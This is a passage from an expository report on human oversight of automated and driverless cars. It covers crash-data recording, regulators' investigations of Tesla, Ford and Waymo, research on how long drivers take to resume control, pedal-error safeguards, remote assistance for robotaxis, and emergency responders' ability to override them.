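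Even when investigators know of a crash, they may not be able to reconstruct it. No US rule requires cars to record what a Level 2 system was doing. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored BlueCruise data recorded nothing. In the Philadelphia crash, the module saved only the last 2 seconds before impact, too little to establish when the Genesis had moved out of the way. Neither car recorded whether its speed-limiting cruise control was on, and without Ford's help, police could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was running. European rules require new cars to record the state of their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA had planned to consider extending its own rules in a similar way but dropped the plan in 2025.

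The NTSB recommended that new Level 2 cars record whether the system was available and engaged, what warnings it gave and any faults. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a driver ignored a warning or never got one. The NTSB also recommended that the cars automatically notify the manufacturer after a reportable crash.

### The investigations of Tesla

NHTSA has examined Tesla's systems more than any other maker's. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. Since 2016 it has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, including a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise, Carrier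 Management (2026) reported.

Two broader investigations concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also works on city streets. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system. NHTSA opened one investigation in October 2025, after reports that cars had run red lights or moved into the wrong lane. It covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua reprinted in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. One possible explanation, based on Victor and colleagues' experiment, is that a driver sees the light, expects the car to stop as usual, and realises too late that it won't.

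The other investigation, which began in October 2024, concerns fog, sun glare and dust. By March 2026 it covered more than 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, and NHTSA had upgraded it to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the upgrade means the regulator has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. NHTSA had not yet found the cars defective.

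Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras and is designed to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, reports evidence that the system sometimes failed to recognise poor visibility or warned drivers too late to respond. Tesla had already updated the software. In some cases the car also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who relied on the warning would have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

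## Taking control back from the car

A driver may take back control because the car issues a takeover request, or because she decides to brake or steer without one. In both cases she can act too late or too abruptly, or press the wrong pedal.

### The steps of a takeover

A driver might be reading on her phone while her car drives itself towards roadworks. When the alert to take over sounds, she has to notice it, look up, understand which lane is closed and decide whether to brake or change lanes. She then has to put down the phone, get her hands and feet to the controls and act. Finally, she has to stabilise the car at a safe speed and in the right position.

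A driver may complete one step of taking back control without the others. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a driver who glances at the road and says "I'm ready" when the car prompts her to look ahead. She may have understood the road layout, or she may only be complying. If the car hands over control as soon as its camera detects her eyes on the road, it may do so too early.

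In a simulator experiment with 19 people, Shaer and Kun found that drivers asked to take back control often switched between the road and their other task instead of simply stopping the task. They were more likely to do this when they had more time.

Takeover time is the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. The time budget is the time from the request until the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. If the request comes 7 seconds before the roadworks and the driver first steers after 3 seconds, she has 4 seconds left to change lanes and stabilise the car.

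### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers varied even more.

The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton also found that drivers took longer when they had more time. Those given 3 seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds took 3.04. Takeover time therefore depends on how quickly drivers choose to respond as well as on how quickly they can.

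Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence of what causes the differences. An asterisk in the table marks a result from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having had one's eyes closed* | 1.19 seconds slower |
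| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds faster |
| A request, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

Holding a device slows drivers largely because moving their arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the car's request to take over. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently. A screen mounted near the windscreen might be safer. The researchers found no clear effect of age, perhaps because older drivers respond more slowly but put it off less.

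At 130 km/h, a car covers 36 metres a second, so it travels 98 metres during a takeover of average length. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than that average would take about 8 seconds, during which the car would travel 289 metres. If the driver then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car would need another 93 metres to stop.

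The takeovers in that experiment were not urgent, and the same driver would probably respond faster in an emergency. But if she took 8 seconds and had only the 7 seconds of warning common in experiments, she would reach the obstacle before she touched the controls. The review of 100 articles found that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so designing for the average driver leaves some people with too little time.

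Published averages may also underestimate how long ordinary drivers need to take over. In 92 of the 129 studies Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people took part in more than one condition, and people get faster with practice. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. A driver who gets her first takeover request after months of uneventful motorway trips may do worse than the experiments suggest.

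Liang and colleagues also discuss 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. But trained test drivers who were already watching the road probably made most of these, so that average is a poor guide to how fast someone can put down a book and take over.

### Why a fast takeover may be a bad one

A driver who swerves one second after the car asks for a takeover has a shorter takeover time than one who checks her mirror and changes lanes after three seconds, but may hit a car in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

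A short takeover time can also be a sign that the situation was already dangerous. If one car issues takeover requests 3 seconds before a hazard and another issues them 10 seconds before, the first car's drivers will probably take over faster but have less time to avoid a crash.

Carmakers therefore need to measure what happens after the first input, including how hard the driver brakes, how far the car strays from its lane and how close it comes to a collision. Some improvements may not show up in takeover times. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers did not respond faster when requests indicated where the hazard was, but these requests could still help them choose the right response.

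### Giving drivers enough time

One earlier review concluded that a fully distracted driver needed at least 7 seconds to take back control, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe time budget, because crashes may depend on extremely slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages reveal little about such responses.

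A car can give drivers much more notice when the place where it will stop driving is set in advance, such as a motorway exit. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* reports that researchers have recommended up to 60 seconds' notice in such cases. However, drivers with this much notice may misjudge how urgent the takeover is.

Staged requests tell drivers when to prepare and when to take over. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested a sequence of information, warning and command with 32 people in a simulator. For example, the car might first announce that its exit is coming up, then warn the driver to prepare, and finally tell her to take the wheel. With staged requests, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner than with a single request, and their mental workload was lower. Drivers who otherwise waited until the final command benefited most. Staged requests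 are less useful for a hazard that the car has only just detected, because there may be no time for the earlier stages.

Another proposal is to adapt the time budget to the driver and the road. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) suggests that the car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. In a simulator, 57 people each took over nine times, always with a budget of 7 seconds. In heavier traffic, they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt they had less time. A fixed budget that is comfortable on an empty motorway may therefore be too short on a busy one.

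Drivers did best when they had about 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input. If the car predicted a takeover time of 3 seconds, it would request a takeover 8 to 9 seconds before the hazard. The slow driver who needs 8 seconds would get 13 to 14 seconds of warning. At 130 km/h, the car would then have to recognise the hazard from about half a kilometre away.

This experiment is weak evidence for a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. Everyone had 7 seconds, so only drivers who took over within 2 seconds had that much time left. They may have done well because they were more alert or more skilful. If so, slower drivers given the same buffer might not do as well. To find out, researchers would have to vary the buffer independently of how fast people respond.

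Drivers can also get too much warning. A driver who is asked to take over long before she can see why may treat the request as a false alarm or go back to her film. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers preferred 7 seconds of warning to 9, and paid more attention to their other task when they had 9.

### When nobody responds

A car with conditional automation needs a fallback for when the driver is asleep, ill or too absorbed to respond. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3, requires the car to escalate a request to take over no later than 4 seconds after the request begins. If the driver still does not respond, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but it must wait until at least 10 seconds after the request unless the car or the system has a severe failure. Mercedes-Benz also gives its drivers 10 seconds to resume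 control.

During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h, it would travel 361 metres in the first 10 seconds after the request and another 163 metres while braking at that limit, stopping after about 19 seconds and just over half a kilometre.

If the car stops in a motorway lane, it becomes the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The original regulation covered only speeds up to 60 km/h and required the car to stay in its lane. A later version allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes, so a car can reach the hard shoulder if there is one beside it and enough room to move across.

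A takeover request is no use if a collision is a second or two away. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when one is imminent, in line with Bainbridge's advice.

### Stepping in without a request

A driver can override most Level 2 systems with the brake, the steering wheel or the accelerator, or cancel them with a button or stalk. Braking usually switches off the automatic speed control. Turning the wheel may switch off the automatic steering or only overrule it while the driver keeps turning. Pressing the accelerator often makes the car go faster without switching the system off. While the driver presses the pedal, the cruise control generally will not brake for the car ahead, and it may resume control of the speed when she lifts her foot.

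These differences can confuse a driver about what she is controlling. If the system stops steering when she brakes, she needs to be ready to steer. If it keeps steering when she accelerates, she may think she has taken over completely when she has not.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied how people intervene on ordinary roads. They collected 20 seconds of video and vehicle data for each of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They concentrated on 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, leaving out those before a turn, lane change or stop at a red light.

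In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second. An investigator who knew only when the system switched off could wrongly conclude that it had switched off on its own and that the driver had then reacted.

Taking over did not immediately remove the danger. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5% of cases, the lowest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the 5 seconds after that moment than in the 5 seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

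Those drivers may still have been braking hard enough. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the car slowed by 2 metres per second squared relative to the one ahead, it would close only 25 metres of the gap before the speeds matched, and there would be no collision. But the time to collision would still fall at first. It would rise immediately only if the relative deceleration exceeded the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which here is 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5 metres per second squared.

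Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. About 43% happened as the car rapidly approached a vehicle ahead, and 11% after another vehicle suddenly cut in. In 30% of the rapid approaches, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. This may mean the system had not properly detected the vehicle, though the recordings cannot show which part of the system was responsible.

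The drivers may not be typical owners of these cars. All the recordings came from equipment running software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, although the factory system was driving in about two-thirds of them. People who install such equipment probably know more than most about what their cars can do, and other drivers might intervene later.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

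An override can also put a car in danger. At about 8.03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street in Katy with a 30 mph speed limit. The 44-year-old driver had engaged Full Self-Driving. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right, but the car went straight on and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed at more than 70 mph, with over five times the kinetic energy it would have had at the speed limit. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

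*Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. His statement is compatible with the NTSB's findings, since a driver can press the accelerator while the system is engaged. The article's headline describes the car as "being steered by a human", but the NTSB's findings concern the accelerator and do not establish whether the driver or the software was steering.

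No one has established the probable cause of the crash or whether the driver meant to press the accelerator. He may have intended to speed up, mistaken the pedal for the brake or pressed it involuntarily. The NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash when it published these findings in July.

If the software would have slowed down and turned right, the driver's override was harmful, whether or not he intended it. If the software would also have driven into the house, the override was harmful only if the higher speed made the outcome worse. The accelerator data cannot show which would have happened, because they record only what the driver did.

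### Guarding against pedal errors

In a pedal error, a driver presses the wrong pedal, usually the accelerator instead of the brake. Because she thinks she is braking, she may press harder when the car speeds up. Automation could plausibly make pedal errors more likely, because a driver whose feet have been resting on the floor has to find the pedals again, perhaps in a hurry. The Katy crash is evidence for this only if investigators establish that the driver pressed the wrong pedal.

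A car could ignore or weaken a sudden full press of the accelerator, but drivers sometimes need full power, for example to clear a railway crossing or get out of the way of a lorry. Suppose 1 in 1,000 full presses is a mistake, and a safeguard catches 90% of mistakes but also limits 1% of deliberate presses. In 100,000 full presses, it would catch 90 mistakes and limit 999 deliberate presses. The safeguard would be worthwhile only if an uncorrected mistake did more than about 11 times as much harm, on average, as limiting a deliberate press.

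The safeguard works much better where few people would deliberately press the pedal to the floor. If the car is facing a wall and 1 in 10 full presses is a mistake, the same safeguard would catch 9,000 mistakes in 100,000 presses and wrongly limit only 900 deliberate presses. A UN regulation on pedal errors that came into force in 2025 focuses on this kind of case, where a driver floors the accelerator from a standstill with an obstacle just ahead. A safeguard built only to pass the regulation's test might do nothing in a car already moving along a street.

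The UN rule on automated lane keeping also lets the car reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This could prevent some harmful overrides, but if the car misidentifies a shadow as a wall while a lorry is approaching from the side, it could stop the driver from escaping. A designer could reduce this risk by restoring full power when the driver releases the accelerator and presses it again. Someone who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake may keep pressing, so a second press would suggest that the driver means to accelerate, though a panicking driver might also pump the pedal.

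### Simulating what the car would have done

If a car recorded enough data, an analyst can estimate whether an override was useful or harmful by running a simulation from the same position with the driving software left in control. The override was useful if the simulated car crashes and the real one did not, and harmful if the reverse is true.

In 2020, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published an analysis of its cars in the Phoenix area. They had driven 6.1 million miles with trained drivers who could intervene, and another 65,000 with nobody behind the wheel. The cars had 18 real contacts with other road users or objects, many of them minor. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not disengaged the software, and found another 29 contacts. Counting only the real contacts would have missed 62% of the total and made the software look safer than it was.

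Such results depend on how the simulated car and other road users behave. Suppose a driver brakes 50 metres from a stationary vehicle, while travelling at 20 metres a second. If the software would have started braking half a second after the driver, at 6 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped 7 metres short. If it would have started a full second after the driver, the car would have hit the vehicle at about 23 km/h. A half-second difference in the software's simulated response therefore determines whether the driver prevented a crash or only braked earlier than necessary.

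A carmaker can run its own software in the simulation, but an outside researcher usually has to guess how the software would respond. Even the carmaker has difficulty predicting what other road users would do. If the simulation replays their recorded movements, a cyclist who swerved because the driver braked will still swerve, even though the simulated car does not brake.

Wang and Zhou used simulation differently, to estimate what a human driver would have done in the car's place. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which drivers had taken over and continued to follow the same vehicle. They then simulated one second of human driving at a time in the period before takeovers, when the automation was still driving. They compared the simulated human driving with the automation's using "looming", the closing speed divided by the gap.

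Suppose a car is 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second. Looming, the closing speed divided by the distance, is 0.10 per second. If the automation does not brake, looming rises to 0.11 over the next second. Suppose the model's driver would instead have reduced the closing speed to 4 metres a second, lowering looming to about 0.09. The difference, about 0.02, is the "excess looming". Each 0.01 of excess looming was associated with roughly 20% higher odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second.

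Drivers may tend to step in when the car brakes later or less than they would. But adding excess looming to speed, distance and similar measures only slightly improved the prediction of disengagements. The method also cannot show whether drivers were right to intervene, since a car that brakes later than a person would may still stop in time.

### Steering together with the car

In most overrides of automatic steering, the driver takes full control. The alternative is shared steering, in which the driver and the car turn the wheel together, mentioned earlier as a way to keep drivers engaged. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulator. Its 24 participants repeatedly overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The car stayed at 50 km/h, and participants could only steer.

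On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him. With all-or-nothing steering, the system gave the driver full control once she turned the wheel with more than a small force, and gradually resumed steering after she had relaxed for over a second. With shared steering, the system kept applying force to the wheel while she corrected the car's course.

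Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster with shared steering than with all-or-nothing steering, and did not have to turn the wheel as forcefully. They also kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist, as measured by the lowest time to collision, but by only 0.35 standard deviations. The safety margin is better evidence than the reaction time, because George and colleagues measured reaction time differently in each condition. With shared steering, they recorded when the driver's force began to oppose the system's. With all-or-nothing steering, they recorded when the driver took control. Part of the gap in reaction times may therefore come from this difference in measurement.

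Participants also knew that the system might fail, and it failed on every drive. Each drive lasted under two minutes, so they had little chance to become complacent, and the experiment cannot show whether shared steering would keep someone alert after an hour of uneventful motorway driving. All the participants were between 23 and 36 years old, and George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary.

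Some participants said that shared steering made them feel more in control, and some liked being able to correct the car without taking over completely. Others disliked having to push against it, and one felt less responsible when it seemed to force her into a manoeuvre. Designers therefore have to decide how strongly the system should resist the driver. Stronger resistance may prevent her from swerving by accident but make it harder for her to correct the car's mistakes, such as by steering away from a motorcyclist it has not detected.

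## Overruling a car that has no driver

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct it, and often nobody on board. People can still influence it, but most can only advise it or ask it to stop. The table shows the usual arrangement for driverless taxis in the United States.

| Person | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Answer the car's questions, approve its plan or suggest a path | Steer or brake, at most companies |
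| Passenger | Change the destination, ask the car to pull over or call for help | Drive the car or choose exactly where it stops |
| Police officer or firefighter | Direct the car by hand, or switch off its driving system and move it | Be sure that the car will understand a signal or that the company will answer the phone |

Passengers have the least influence. A Waymo passenger can press a button to make the car pull over, but the software chooses where, so the button doesn't work like a brake pedal. In May 2026, a Waymo taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée home to San Francisco sped through a motorway construction zone with police chasing it. WCBI's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Slade thought they were going to die. Passengers also can't drive away from a threat outside the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic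 Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one passenger was left helpless when vandals attacked a Waymo.

### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice, but the car still does the driving. In its reply to a Senate inquiry, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless lorry company Aurora compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human drivers.

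Motional's reply to the same inquiry describes a typical exchange. A car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends an assistant a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely. If the assistant can't resolve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

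A Waymo car may send a question to a human assistant even when it could proceed without help, and its software keeps control while it waits. Each question goes to an available assistant with the right training, who usually answers within seconds and then returns to a shared pool. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of questions itself before an answer arrives. The software can also reject advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

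Waymo's assistants do not watch particular cars, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. But they see a problem only when a car sends a question, and a car won't send one if its software gives a wrong decision a high confidence rating.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere controls the car's movement directly. Tesla says in its reply that its staff may do this as a last resort. They can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. Specially trained staff can prompt the car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. By February 2026 they had used the tool only in training.

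Connection delays matter much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. If video takes 300 milliseconds to arrive, a car doing 10 mph has moved 1.3 metres by the time the remote driver sees the image, and a car doing 70 mph has moved more than 9 metres. An assistant responding to a request from a stationary car needs several seconds to read it and look at the scene, so the same delay makes little difference.

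### The school bus in Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 12 January 2026, at about 7.55 a.m., a bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up pupils with its lights flashing and both stop arms extended. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

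An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the school bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. There was no collision.

If the car would otherwise have waited, the assistant's answer was a harmful override, because it replaced a correct decision to stop with an illegal and more dangerous one. The NTSB has not established what the car would have done without an answer, or why the assistant gave the wrong one. Four other vehicles had already driven past the bus, which may have made "No" seem plausible.

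All seven companies in the Senate inquiry said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its taxis would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality. This safeguard works when the car can check the advice itself, as it can when a cyclist is about to enter a suggested path. In Austin the car could not check the answer, because it had asked about the one fact that would have shown the answer was wrong. Software that rejects a path only when it would cause a collision will also accept one that is clear but illegal.

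### How much evidence the car should require

Suppose the car's software estimates a 70% chance that the bus's signals are active, and assistants answer one question in 100 incorrectly. In 10,000 such cases, the signals are active in 7,000, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 70 of them. They correctly answer "No" in 2,970 of the other 3,000. So when an assistant answers "No", the signals are active in 70 of 3,040 cases, or about 2.3%.

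By the override rule, the car should then go only if wrongly passing the bus does less than about 42 times the harm of wrongly waiting. Waiting usually delays the car by a minute or so, whereas passing the bus could kill a child, so a single "No" from an assistant this reliable is not enough to justify going.

A second assistant could help. If the two made errors independently, the signals would be active in only about 1 in 4,200 cases where both answered "No". But both would see the same pictures, and glare that hid the stop arms from one would probably hide them from the other. It would be safer for the car to wait until it detects that the bus has folded in its arms or driven away. Waymo could also split the question in two, since "No" might mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off.

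The car can accept a "Yes" with much less evidence, because a mistaken "Yes" only keeps it waiting. That reasoning fails where waiting is also dangerous, such as on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance. Requiring more confirmation also means more questions, which can overwhelm the people answering them.

### The school bus investigations

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, before the January incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, describes how a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its side while children were getting off.

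Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the software was designed to avoid obstructing buses. It could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and move it to clear the road. A car could therefore pass a bus illegally without any mistake by a remote assistant.

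Waymo had installed an update by 17 November 2025. Austin's school district said it recorded more violations after that and that Waymo refused to keep its cars off the road while pupils were getting on and off buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. The NTSB is investigating separately and had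 not determined a probable cause by its preliminary report in March.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward Markey began the Senate inquiry in February 2026 by writing to seven companies. His office published the findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines the findings with the companies' replies. A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second.

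| Company | One-way delay | Where assistants work | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas and California | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
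| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States | No |

Markey's report treats these delays as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. The companies have the better argument, provided their cars can always brake for themselves. The seconds an assistant spends thinking are a bigger concern, because a child could step into the road after the car sends its question.

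About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence but don't need an American one. In his report, Markey objects that road rules differ between countries. Waymo says it trains these assistants in local US rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to staff in the United States. Requiring a US licence is reasonable, but it would not prevent every mistake about US law, since an assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer in Austin.

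All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo and Tesla said that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. May Mobility said its rate was changing quickly and that companies' figures were not comparable. Waymo added that a raw count of requests would be of little use in judging its software, because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. Motional revealed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but without the total number, outsiders cannot tell whether its cars need less help.

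Waymo is right that a raw count could mislead, but that is a reason to publish better figures. A regulator could ask how many of the assistants' answers per million miles changed what the car did, and how many of those were wrong. Companies could report these figures confidentially if publishing them really would help competitors. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and plans legislation that would cover assistants' location, qualifications and delays and set reporting requirements for companies.

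### When many cars ask for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests delayed the answers. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

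Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet that numbered about 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is enough if requests arrive at random, but a power cut makes many cars send requests at the same time. Suppose each assistant needs 20 seconds per request, so that 70 can answer 210 a minute. If 250 a minute arrive, about a fifth more than the assistants can handle, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait almost two minutes.

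Stopped cars can also cause delays by blocking traffic. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. Assistants who deal with each car separately could miss this. Some cars also lost their mobile connection, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, so extra assistants could not have reached them.

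Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and waited up to 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and instructed its cars to pull over and park.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions without sending as many requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check that Waymo introduced as a precaution. The cars still need a safe way to get out of the road when a request goes unanswered.

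### Police, firefighters and closed roads

A police officer directing traffic overrides the traffic lights, and a driverless car has to recognise this. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives these details, but it is a less reliable source than the recall filing it describes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer.

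Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 and said it had already updated the software. The car should have treated the order to stop as binding until the officer withdrew it, as a human driver does after losing sight of an officer behind a lorry.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day because its cars had entered closed motorway lanes. It had issued a similar recall earlier in the year, after 13 incidents in Arizona and California, and resumed motorway driving in the summer. Three cars then separately entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, California. Another tried to get round a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

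The police car was doing a rolling road block, in which an officer weaves across all the lanes with lights flashing so that nobody can pass. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, says the manoeuvre confused him the first time he encountered it, but he knew from common sense to slow down and stay behind the police. Software may have no rule for such a case, and workers clearing debris ahead may assume no traffic is coming.

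California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the company from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. The ban is in effect an override of the whole fleet. It is much slower than an officer's hand signal, but it also applies to mistakes that no officer sees.

If a Waymo stops in the way, emergency workers can switch off its driving system and move the car themselves. Waymo says it added this ability at their request and does not want it to become the default. In March 2026, San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The day before, a stationary Waymo had blocked an ambulance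 on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, forcing the ambulance to reverse and take another route.

Keeping cars away from an emergency takes less time than moving them one by one. Assembly Bill 1777, a California law passed in 2024, lets emergency officials send companies an electronic message marking an area to avoid. From July 2026, a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked that July for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, after Waymos contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July. Proposed federal standards would aim to stop driverless taxis from blocking emergency services.

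### The case for less human intervention

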